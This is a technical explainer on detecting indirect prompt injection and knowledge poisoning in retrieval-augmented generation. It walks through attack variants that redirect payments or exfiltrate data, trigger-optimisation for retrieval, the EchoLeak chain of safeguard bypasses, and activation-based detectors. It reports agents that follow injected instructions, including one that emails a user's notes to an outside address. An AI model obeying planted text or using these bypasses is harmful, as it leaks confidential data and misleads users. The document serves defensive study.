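# Runtime monitoring against indirect prompt injection in retrieval-augmented generation

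## How instructions in a retrieved document reach a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document store for text relevant to a question and puts that text in the prompt of a language model, which then writes the answer. Facebook's AI research team introduced the technique in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Companies use it to get answers from contracts, emails and manuals that the model never saw in training. The same design makes RAG vulnerable, because anyone who can write to the document store, or to anything that feeds it, can put text in the model's prompt, including instructions.

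An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in content the model will read, whereas in a direct prompt injection the user types the instruction. The victim of an indirect injection is the user, who asks an ordinary question and has no reason to suspect the answer.

Runtime monitoring means observing the model, application, operating system or hardware during a run to detect manipulation. Input filtering means inspecting or cleaning retrieved text before the main model reads it. Content isolation means building the system so that retrieved text cannot determine certain actions or answers, even if an attack goes undetected.

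### From stored documents to an answer

At a hypothetical company, staff ask an assistant about suppliers. Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into chunks, which are passages that it stores and retrieves as single units. Chunks should be short enough to avoid mixing several topics but long enough to keep the context that gives them meaning. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (often around a thousand of them), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

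When an employee asks for the payment terms of a supplier, Halden Paper, the software embeds the question too and retrieves the chunks whose stored vectors are closest to it, here five. Closeness usually means cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In many systems, a second model, called a reranker, reorders the candidates before the final selection. A template then combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the five chunks and the question into one prompt, and the model writes its answer. Some assistants can also make a tool call, which is a request for software to do something, such as send an email or run a command. The application carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text.

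Four of the five chunks are genuine: a contract clause that sets payment at 30 days, an old invoice showing Halden's bank account, an email exchange about a confidential discount, and a supplier registration form. The fifth comes from a message that an outsider sent to the accounts mailbox, which the system also indexes. It opens like a routine notice about Halden's payment terms, so it resembles the question, but further down it contains an instruction for whoever is compiling an answer.

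- **Variant A.** The instruction is to give a different bank account as Halden's. The answer states the 30 days correctly and the account wrongly.
- **Variant B.** The instruction is to add a link whose address contains the confidential discount. The figure reaches the attacker's server when the employee clicks, or sooner if the chat window fetches the address by itself.
- **Variant C.** The assistant has an email tool, and the instruction is to send the contract terms to an outside address. The assistant makes the tool call and the email goes out.

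If the fifth chunk merely stated a false account number, with no instruction attached, the attack would be knowledge poisoning.

### One sequence of tokens

A person reading those five chunks would notice that one of them gives orders, and would wonder why. The model has no comparable check. It receives a sequence of tokens (word fragments, each represented by a number) and repeatedly computes a likely next token. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to the system prompt, retrieved documents and user message forming a single stream, with no runtime mechanism to separate the trusted parts from the rest.

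In SQL injection, a similar-looking attack on databases, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the engine never interprets a user's text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that no such fix carries over to language models, because a database engine handles commands and data differently and a language model does not. He preferred to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can trick it into using on the outsider's behalf. He advised limiting what the system can do and logging enough (model inputs and outputs, tool use, failed calls) to notice an attacker who is still refining an attack.

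Developers mark retrieved text as data with separators, role labels or a written warning, and they train models to respect the marks. This helps, but the marks are tokens in the same sequence as the retrieved text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes them as useful engineering that falls short of a hard security boundary. The model has learned to give system instructions more weight than retrieved text, so an attacker needs only to find a phrasing that defeats this training.

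*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible while instructions and data share one representational space and nothing enforces a separation. The result does not rule out perfect prevention in architectures that do enforce one, and it does not estimate how often attacks succeed against a well-trained model. The paper compares the problem to one in ordinary computers, which also keep code and data in shared memory. No single mechanism fixed that vulnerability, so defenders had to combine several layers of protection.

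### Placed, retrieved, followed, harmful

For the attack on the Halden question to succeed, the attacker must place the text somewhere the system indexes, and the search must retrieve it for a question that someone asks. The model must then follow it, and following it must cause harm, either because the employee pays the wrong account or because an outside server receives the discount. A monitor's designer therefore has to distinguish *injection presence*, in which the prompt contains an injected instruction, from *attack success*, in which the model follows it.

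Most earlier experiments skipped retrieval by putting the malicious text straight into the prompt, or by having the user ask about the latest email when that email was the planted one. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether malicious text would be retrieved. It used 11 document collections from BEIR, a standard benchmark for search engines, with between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents each. For each collection, the researchers sampled 100 questions, planted one malicious text per question, and counted how often it appeared among the top five results, a measure known as Recall@5. A bare injected instruction never appeared in the top five in any collection, because it has too little in common with the question.

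So they split the planted text in two. An attack fragment *D* carries the instruction, and a short trigger fragment *x* in front of it exists only to get the whole text retrieved. For a question *q* and an embedding model *E*, the attacker looks for the *x* that maximises

$$f(x) = \cos\big(E(q),\, E(x \,\|\, D)\big)$$

where ‖ joins the two texts. The search returns the planted text once *f(x)* exceeds the similarity of the fifth-best genuine document. The attacker cannot see the collection, and so cannot know that threshold, and just pushes *f* as high as it will go by sampling short strings of tokens, keeping the best scorers and sampling more like them. This requires access to the embedding model but no view of its internals. It took at most 150,000 calls, for as little as $0.21 per question on a commercial service.

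With triggers of 5 to 10 tokens, recall was near perfect on seven of the eleven collections. MS MARCO (passages from web search) and ArguAna (arguments and counterarguments) were more resistant, needing about 15 tokens for recall typically above 80%, so the "near-100%" in the paper's abstract is somewhat overstated. Collection size made no visible difference, but competition from genuine documents did. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had a similarity to the question of up to 0.82 where the attack failed, compared with an average of 0.75 where it worked. A company store with four decent documents about Halden Paper probably offers weak competition.

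The recall figures are best read as what an informed attacker achieves against plain vector search. The trigger targets a particular question, though rewording the question lowered recall by less than 10% on most collections. The attacker also has to know or guess the embedding model. A trigger built on the smallest Qwen3 model succeeded only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model. The attack worked almost perfectly on all eight models tested, but that comparison used one collection of financial questions. Chang and colleagues did not test reranking, or hybrid search that combines vectors with keyword matching. Mu and colleagues describe hybrid search as now the mainstream approach.

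Retrieving the planted text did not guarantee that the model would follow it, either. In a test on the Enron email archive, with ten employee questions and five repetitions, the planted email with its trigger was retrieved at least 98% of the time for GPT-4o working as a single agent. But GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer in only 2% of runs, or 16% when the planted text also repeated the question. It mailed a phishing link to the user's whole contact list in more than 90% of runs. It ran a malicious script in 2 to 4% of runs alone and in up to 80% when several agents divided the work, possibly because the agent that ran the code never received the email that led to it. GPT-4o is an old model, so these attack success rates are not a reliable guide to current models. The retrieval results may stay relevant longer, since they depend on the embedding model, not the model that writes the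 answer.

### Attacks on deployed systems

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications built with GPT-4. In one case, text on a web page that was invisible to human visitors redirected the assistant in the browser's sidebar. An attacker could plant such text on a page and wait for a search to find it, or send it by email, as in the Halden example. The researchers showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often it did.

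EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example of variant B in a real product. Copilot searches an employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats to answer questions, so anyone who can email the employee can add text to what it searches. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) described how his team at Aim Security got a single email retrieved for many different questions. They made the email long, so that Copilot would presumably cut it into many chunks, and repeated the instructions under headings on common workplace topics. This simple method succeeded even though the team did not know how Copilot's search worked internally. Ravia gave no retrieval rate.

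The rest of the attack chain bypassed three safeguards. The email got past Microsoft's injection classifier by addressing its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Copilot removed external links from its answers but missed links written in an alternative syntax. The attackers had Copilot produce an image instead of a link because the chat window fetches images automatically, so the victim only had to use Copilot normally, without clicking anything. A browser rule blocked images from unknown sites, so the attackers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams address that the rule allowed, and Teams forwarded it to their server with the stolen data in it.

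Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the private report to January 2025, Microsoft's fix on its own servers to May and the public disclosure to June. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and Microsoft knew of no customer whom anyone had attacked this way. EchoLeak is therefore evidence of an open path through a production system with several defences in place, and not of an actual theft. (Aim Security also sold guardrails against this type of attack.)

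A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. The provider's own servers sent the request carrying the data, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another Copilot leak, which required the victim to click a crafted link. The attack did not need a retrieved document, so a monitor that watches only retrieved chunks would have missed it.

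There is less evidence of attempts by real attackers. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, used the Gemini model to classify the intent of each hit, and checked the results by hand. Most raw hits were false positives, such as articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, text meant to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts. It judged the attacks unsophisticated. The search would also miss injections worded like the EchoLeak email, which contain none of the phrases it looked for.

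Other companies have found more specific examples. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers Google's results and those of the security firm Forcepoint, whose researchers found a web page that spelled out a complete PayPal transaction for agents able to make payments. They also saw the same templates on several domains, which suggested shared tools. The email security company Barracuda described a close counterpart to Variant A in research dated October 7, 2026, which Infosecurity Magazine reported. An invoice email contained hidden text telling the recipient's AI to add an urgent change of vendor payment details to its summary. These reports do not establish how common successful attacks are.

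### Scoring a detector

Suppose a monitor gives each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and a tester tries it on four attacks and five harmless runs.

| Runs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Attacks | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Harmless | 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 |

With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags three of the four attacks (a true-positive rate of 75%) and one of the five harmless runs (a false-positive rate of 20%). With the threshold at 0.75, it flags none of the harmless runs but misses a second attack, so the true-positive rate falls to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0%.

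AUROC, which does not depend on a chosen alarm level, is the probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless run. The table has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the attack scores higher in 17 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.0. A monitor with a respectable AUROC can still perform poorly at the alarm level a company needs. This one misses half the attacks if the company tolerates no false alarms.

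All these figures depend on what the tester counts as an attack. If the planted Halden chunk reaches the prompt and the model ignores it, the run counts as an attack when testing a detector of injection presence, but as harmless when testing a detector of attack success. The share of alarms that will be genuine in daily use can't be calculated from the two rates alone, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of all monitored items that are attacks.

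## Deciding which attacks to watch for and where they leave traces

Anyone planning a monitor should first decide which harms it needs to detect, then work out what evidence those harms would leave. A company that starts with the data it already collects, such as server logs, may build a monitor that cannot detect the harm the company fears most.

Security engineers usually sort harm into three kinds, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to RAG. An attack on integrity makes the system give or act on content the attacker chose. An attack on confidentiality extracts protected information, and an attack on availability makes the system refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions. In the Halden example, the wrong account number (Variant A) is an integrity failure. The link carrying the discount (Variant B) and the email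 to an outsider (Variant C) breach confidentiality. A planted text that made the assistant refuse every question about Halden would be an attack on availability.

Most research on these outcomes concerns integrity. Among 37 papers on prompt injection attacks, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 30 that aimed at integrity, four at confidentiality and two at availability. An accounts department should still rank the outcomes by what each would cost it, not by how many papers study them.

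### Which layer could register each outcome

Four layers of the system might hold evidence of an attack. The model's internals are its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. The application trace is the RAG software's chronological record of the chunks it retrieved, the prompt, the model's outputs and the tool calls in a run. The operating system and network layer covers the programs that start, the files they open and the connections they make. The hardware layer supplies telemetry (measurements that a system reports about its own operation), such as processor activity, memory traffic and power draw.

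| Outcome | Model internals | Application trace | Operating system and network | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A: wrong account number in the answer | Possibly unusual activations | The planted chunk and the wrong number, as text | Same programs and connections as for a correct answer | Same kind of work as for a correct answer |
| Variant B: link containing the discount | Possibly unusual activations | The link, with the discount in its address | A request to an outside server, from whichever machine fetches the link | Almost nothing on the model's machine |
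| Variant C: contract terms emailed to an outsider | Possibly unusual activations | A tool call with recipient and message | A connection to a mail service | A short burst of processor and network activity |
| Knowledge poisoning: false account number, no instruction | Possibly unusual activations, but no instruction to detect | The false chunk, its source and the wrong number | As for Variant A | As for Variant A |

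Only whoever runs the model can use the first column, because a company that rents a model through a commercial interface normally gets back text but no activations.

Variant C leaves evidence at every layer, but the lower layers reveal less. The trace contains the recipient's address and the message. The operating system may record only a connection to the company's usual mail provider, with the recipient hidden by encryption, as it would be for a legitimate email. The burst of processor activity could have almost any cause. For Variant B, where to look depends on whether the employee's machine or, as in ShadowLeak, the AI provider's fetches the link.

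### Why a wrong answer looks normal from below

Suppose the Halden assistant answers the same question twice, with the same five chunks in otherwise identical prompts. In one run the model ignores the planted instruction and gives the right account number, and in the other it follows the instruction and gives the attacker's. If the two numbers split into equally many tokens, the answers have the same length, so the model makes the same number of passes through the same weights, the machine moves about the same amount of data through memory, and a reply of the same size leaves over the same connection. The runs differ in the values inside the calculation, which appear in neither system logs nor counts of processor operations, so a monitor below the application has almost no way to tell the two runs apart.

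This is an inference from how the software works. It fits the argument Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) make in *AgentSight* that system-level data alone cannot distinguish an agent writing an analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one. But all their tests involved agents with tools, so they do not show whether the inference holds when a model only returns an answer.

The inference is weakest where an attack changes how much work the model does. A model that reasons at length before answering might spend longer on a prompt that contains a conflict, and a long planted chunk adds tokens. But genuine questions and documents also vary in length, so the monitor would have to find a small difference within a large natural variation. Even without these effects, the work is only approximately the same, because some models send different tokens through different parts of the network,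 and a chip's power draw can vary slightly with the values it processes. These differences would help the monitor only if they came from the manipulation, not just from a 7 replacing a 3 in the account number.

An answer can also trigger an action. If a payment program reads the account number and makes the transfer, this produces events, possibly on another machine. Planting the text also produces events, because a message arrives and the indexing software stores new vectors, but every other incoming email produces the same kinds of events.

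Some operating-system monitors read the model's traffic before the application encrypts it, so they capture the wrong account number. But they capture it as text and, like an application-level monitor, still need a way of detecting that it is wrong. For a system that only answers questions, the application trace is therefore a much better place to start than hardware counters. The company can also monitor the model's activations where it can read them.

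### Events without meaning, and monitors that attackers can silence

Where an attack does leave low-level events, someone still has to work out what they mean, a problem engineers call the semantic gap. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes to the crontab, the file in which a Linux machine keeps commands to run on a schedule. The operating system records the same event whether the user wanted a nightly backup or an attacker wanted a way into the machine.

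In one attack scenario, the agent schedules a command that runs an hour later and opens a connection to the attacker. An application log records, at most, the installation of the command, because the machine's scheduler runs it without the agent. A system log records the connection, and good system-level tracking can link it to the agent's process, but not to the request that caused it, because that request travelled in encrypted traffic. A monitor that stops watching when the agent's answer appears would miss the connection.

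Application traces also have gaps, because they cover only the events that the application's instrumentation exposes (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Agent-Warden*). If an assistant ran a script that copied the whole contract folder, the trace might show only one successful tool call.

If the monitor sits where it has the best view of the system, an attacker who takes over the system can silence it. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes this trade-off for ordinary computers. A monitor on the host has an excellent view of the host's software, but once an attacker compromises the host, the monitor is "easily blinded" and may begin to report misleading data. A monitor on the network is harder to attack but has a much poorer view.

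They proposed running the host as a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and monitoring it from the hypervisor, the software layer underneath. The monitor can read all of the machine's memory from there, but it gets only raw memory pages and register contents. It has to use knowledge of the operating system to reconstruct files and processes from them. *RealmEye* (2026) describes this reconstruction as the central challenge in a field now two decades old. A helper program inside the virtual machine would supply the missing information, but *On Benchmarking Intrusion Detection Systems in Virtualized Environments* (2014) warns that it would also put part of the monitor back within the attacker's reach.

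Every placement therefore depends on a trust boundary, the line between components an attacker may control and those the designer assumes are out of reach. Cui and colleagues put their monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and assume the attacker has not taken control of it. Monitoring from the hypervisor requires a trustworthy hypervisor, and *RealmEye* points out that this assumption no longer holds for confidential virtual machines, which protect their memory from the hypervisor as well.

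How much this matters to a RAG operator depends on what an injected instruction can affect. In Variants A, B and C, the attacker influences what the model writes but does not control the server, so the application's logging continues normally. The danger becomes serious when the assistant can run commands on the machine that stores its logs.

### False statements without instructions

A planted text need not contain an instruction. In *PoisonedRAG*, the original knowledge-poisoning attack on RAG, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) picked a question and a false answer, then planted text that stated the answer as fact. When the question was who runs OpenAI, one planted text was a short invented news item in which Tim Cook leaves Apple to take the job.

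The attacker has a language model write a passage *I* of about 30 words, then checks that a model given only *I* as context produces the false answer. Getting a passage that passed this check took fewer than three attempts on average. As in the attack by Chang and colleagues, text added in front of *I* gets the passage retrieved, but an attacker with no access to the embedding model can use the question itself as that text.

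Zou and colleagues planted five such texts per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Google's PaLM 2 model gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the target questions in the three collections. The setting favoured the attacker, because the system retrieved five texts per question and nearly all of them were planted, which left the model little other evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. One false chunk among Halden's four genuine ones would face more competition, though perhaps not much, because a notice that Halden has changed banks would not contradict the old invoice.

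For comparison, Zou and colleagues also planted explicit instructions to give the false answer. These succeeded on 62%, 93% and 71% of questions. The rates were lower in the first and third collections partly because the search retrieved fewer of the instructions there. The two attacks are hard to tell apart in practice, because a real supplier might well write both a statement, such as "Halden's account has changed", and an instruction, such as "please use the new account from now on".

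A detector of injected instructions will miss a plain false statement because the statement contains no instruction. A monitor that checks whether the model has strayed from the user's request will also miss it, because the model does what the user asked, but with false information. If the assistant could also make payments, even the tool call would match the request.

The model's activations may still show signs of an attack. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt to distinguish runs in which the model had retrieved accurate text and answered correctly from runs in which it had retrieved poisoned text and given the attacker's answer. Across three sets of questions and five models, the classifier flagged 97% to 99.9% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of the correct ones.

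So poisoning can leave a trace inside the model even when the planted text contains no instruction, but it is less clear that the trace reflects falsehood. The planted texts came from attack tools that produce recognisable patterns, such as opening with some version of the question, and the classifier may partly have learned those patterns. The experiment also left out honest mistakes, such as answers based on genuine but outdated invoices, which will be common in an accounts department. The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and are now old.

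In the application trace, a monitor can check where a chunk came from and whether it disagrees with the others. Its wording is a poor guide because, as Xu and colleagues observe, fluent poisoned text that fits the surrounding collection undermines defences that expect it to look anomalous. They found 42 papers mainly about attacks that plant content before retrieval, but only four mainly about defences at that stage, such as tracking where stored text came from. For Halden, the suspicious facts would be that the new account number appears in a single outside email, that the email arrived recently, and that the invoice gives a different number. A monitor can use these facts only if the application recorded them.

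### The minimum record

Suppose the employee pays the wrong account and Halden complains three weeks later. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents RAGForensics, a system for finding the texts that caused a wrong answer. It starts from the user's question and the incorrect output, retrieves the texts likely to be poisoned, and identifies those responsible, repeating until no poisoned text remains among the top results. An operator who kept neither the question nor the output could not use it. Searching the current store also fails if someone has since edited or deleted the planted message.

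For each run, an operator should therefore keep at least the following, under one run identifier and with times:

- the user's question, and the identifier and version of every retrieved chunk, with old versions kept so that an investigator can read what the model read;
- each chunk's source and author, and how it entered the store;
- each chunk's retrieval rank, before and after any reranking, which helps to show whether someone built the text to match the question;
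- the final prompt exactly as the model received it, since the template may have cut or reordered the chunks;
- the model's raw output, before the chat window turns a link or image address into something clickable or fetches it;
- every tool call, with its arguments, its result and any failure.

With this record, the investigator can find the chunk that contained the false number, see whether it also contained an instruction, and search for other runs that retrieved it. That search matters most in the first hours, because other employees may have received the same false number. For an email, the author field is only the sender's address, which an attacker can forge, so the route into the store (here, the accounts mailbox) is often more reliable.

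The application should send the log to a separate machine where the assistant can add entries but not change or delete them. The log will hold copies of the confidential text that the assistant retrieves, including Halden's discount, so it needs access controls at least as strict as those on the originals. The assistant's search must never index the log, or the assistant could retrieve the planted instruction again.

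## Reading the model's internal state

A company that runs the language model itself can read the model's activations, many of them before the model produces the first word of its answer. A detector using these activations could raise an alarm before the employee sees a false account number for Halden. Several such detectors have near-perfect published scores, but they do not all measure the same thing, and the scores are partly due to how researchers build the tests.

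### Activations, attention and probes

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer adds to each vector, so in the upper layers the vector for "account" can also reflect whose account it is and what the surrounding text asks for. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, one kind of activation. Detectors usually read the hidden state of the last prompt token, because the model computes the first token of its answer from that token's final vector. Anything in the prompt that affects that first token has to reach this vector.

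Information moves between tokens through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head then adds information from those tokens to the current token's vector in proportion to the weights. Even a small model such as Qwen2-1.5B has 336 heads.

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state *h* and computes

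$$z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *p* is the estimated probability that the prompt belongs to the class of interest, for example prompts that contain an injection. With a toy hidden state of two numbers, *h* = (2, −1), weights *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, *z* is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and *p* is about 0.82. To find *w* and *b*, researchers collect *N* examples, label each with *y* = 1 or *y* = 0, and minimise

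$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The language model itself stays unchanged, and the extra calculation costs almost nothing. But the training procedure will use any difference between the two sets of examples, including differences that have nothing to do with what the labels are supposed to mean.

### What each method computes

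TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2025, compares the model's state before and after it reads external text. According to Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, it takes the difference between the two hidden states and classifies it with logistic regression (in effect a linear probe) at several layers. For the Halden question, the calculation at layer *l* would be

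$$\Delta^{l} = h^{l}(\text{question, chunks}) - h^{l}(\text{question})$$

An injected instruction should shift the model's representation of its task, while text that only supplies facts should leave it mostly unchanged. Genuine chunks also change the hidden state, so a classifier has to learn from examples which changes indicate a new task.

Attention Tracker (Hung and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights instead. Call the user's instruction *I* and the external text *D*, and let *A(I)* and *A(D)* be the total weight that a head gives to each when the model processes the last token of the prompt. The head's focus score is

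$$F = \frac{A(I)}{A(I) + A(D)}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its weight to the employee's question, 0.20 to the chunks and the rest to other parts of the prompt. Its focus score is 0.6. If an injected instruction changes the question's weight to 0.10 and the chunks' weight to 0.40, the score falls to 0.2.

Only some heads react this way, so the method first selects them on a small set of harmless and attacked examples. It keeps a head if

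$$(\mu_{\text{harmless}} - 4s_{\text{harmless}}) - (\mu_{\text{attack}} + 4s_{\text{attack}}) > 0$$

where *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the head's focus score in each group. The detector then averages the focus scores of the selected heads and raises an alarm when the average is low. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, did the selection with 30 ordinary sentences and 30 synthetic injections, which left 19 heads in one model and 12 in another. Attention Tracker's developers claimed that heads selected once on synthetic data would work on other kinds of text without further training.

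PIShield, also from 2025, applies a linear probe to the hidden state of the prompt's last token at a single layer. In their version, Gupta and Tembey fitted a separate probe at every candidate layer on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts, then kept the layer with the best accuracy on another 170 pairs.

The method known as InstructDetector examines the external text alone, without the user's question. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, combined two measurements from the fourteenth layer of Llama-3.1-8B. One is the hidden state of the text's last token. The other is a gradient, which gives the effect that a small change in each of the model's parameters would have on a chosen output. The output here is "Sure", a typical beginning of a reply to an instruction:

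$$g = \nabla_\theta\big[-\log P_\theta(\text{“Sure”} \mid D)\big]$$

where *θ* stands for the parameters of that layer's attention mechanism. After compressing the gradient, the researchers fed both measurements to a small neural network trained on 200 texts, half of them with an inserted instruction. It classified 99.6% of texts correctly when the test texts resembled the training data (Wikipedia articles) and 96.9% when both the articles and the instructions came from new sources. TaskTracker managed 95.95% and 89.45% on the same texts. The gradients contributed little, since hidden states alone reached 99.3% and 96.2%.

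These figures come from tests in which half the texts contained an attack. An accuracy of 96.9% means 62 errors in 2,000 texts, a high error rate for a company where nearly every document would be harmless. The harmless texts in the tests were encyclopedia and news articles, which seldom contain instructions, whereas an accounts department's documents are full of phrases such as "please pay within 30 days".

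Exposure probes are designed for agents, which read many pieces of external text during one task. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained these probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, a Slack account and a travel-booking service. They recorded the agent's hidden state at the last token before each reply. They labeled each state *y* = 1 if the latest tool result contained an injection and *y* = 0 otherwise, whether or not the agent obeyed the injection.

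The tests covered eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in settings where the application, the attack wording and the system prompt were all absent from the training data. The AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. Each figure comes from the layer that did best on that same test, so a company that had to choose a layer in advance would probably get slightly worse results. The signal was strongest around the start of the reply and weaker once the agent had written its tool call, so a monitor should read the internal state before the model starts writing.

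### Presence and success in the same test

All these methods produce a suspicion score, but different methods may give high scores to different attacks. Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, compared five methods on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each model received 2,000 attacks, and the comparison set contained 1,000 harmless prompts. Every prompt had a trusted task followed by external content. A separate language model judged that Qwen had materially carried out the attacker's request in 800 of the attacks and Gemma in 569.

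The comparison covered Attention Tracker, PIShield, an exposure probe and two methods adapted from interpretability research, Role Confusion and J-Lens. Role Confusion uses a probe that distinguishes system messages from user, assistant and tool messages to measure how closely the model's internal representation of external text resembles that of a system message. J-Lens translates hidden states into words that the model is disposed to produce later, and a probe then uses the presence of words such as "injection", "fake" and "fraud" to detect injections. The version of J-Lens in this comparison also used the first 20 tokens of the response, so it could not stop a response before it began.

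The table gives the AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the harmless prompts.

| Method | Trained or selected to detect | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | An injection in the latest tool result | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
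| Role Confusion | The role of a message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | Injected prompts, through attack-related words | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | Injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Of the five detectors, PIShield was best at detecting failed attacks and Attention Tracker was best at detecting successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection produces a strong internal signal that something is wrong, which also helps the model refuse. A subtler injection may produce a weaker signal but influence the answer more. To follow an injected instruction, the model has to draw on it when it starts to write, and Attention Tracker roughly measures this.

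The overall score can therefore lead a buyer to choose the wrong detector. On Gemma, PIShield's AUROC over all 2,000 attacks was 0.935 and Attention Tracker's was 0.707, but 1,431 of those attacks had failed, so the overall figure mostly reflects attacks that would have done no harm. This problem gets worse as models become more robust. In Dong and colleagues' data, the 753-billion-parameter model GLM-5.2 obeyed only 0.4% of the injections it read.

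A company that wants to hold back harmful answers should compare detectors on successful attacks. If it wants to find and delete planted documents, it should include failed attacks too, since a document that one model ignores may work on the model that replaces it.

The explanation is less certain than the numbers because the successful and failed attacks were different texts, which may also have differed in wording, length or type. To get more successes, the researchers had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions, which ended with an extra command to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request. Text at the end of a prompt may attract attention whether or not the attack succeeds, and these versions made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma. But they made up only 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen, where Attention Tracker showed the same pattern, so they are unlikely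 to explain all of it. The researchers had also altered some methods to fit the common layout. The exposure probe, for instance, learned from multi-step agent tasks and then had to classify single prompts. The ranking applies to the methods as tested, on two fairly small models.

Other evidence also shows that detecting an injection is different from predicting whether it will succeed. Role Confusion found that attack success rose from 2% among the injections its probe scored as least like a user's message to 70% among those it scored as most like one. Gupta and Tembey also cite BASIS (2026), in which a probe for the presence of an injection had an AUROC of 1.000 across six models, but only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A probe trained directly on success reached 0.953. Dong and colleagues' probes trained on success did less well, with AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891 on Qwen3-8B,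 compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for their probes trained on exposure. The last two studies used different tasks and kinds of probe, so it is hard to say how well a monitor could predict success in general.

### Recognising an attack and acting on it anyway

Dong and colleagues tested whether a model that registers an injection also resists it. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model from April 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it acts. They took 634 points, all from the hardest settings in the banking and travel applications, where the agent had just read an injection and the probe had correctly flagged it. GPT-5.4 then read the agent's reasoning and next action.

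In 196 cases (30.9%), the agent never mentioned a risk in its reasoning. In 298 (47.0%), it recognised the risk but did not defend itself successfully. This group includes agents that carried out the attacker's task, took a step towards it, or merely failed to defend themselves, so the figure is not an attack success rate. Only 140 cases (22.1%) combined an explicit defensive judgement with a safe action.

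In one run, the user asked for a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sundays. As part of an experimental defence, the researchers started the agent's reasoning with an instruction not to carry out tasks found in tool results. The agent compared restaurants sensibly and chose one, but then emailed its notes to an outside address, following the instructions in the prompt injection.

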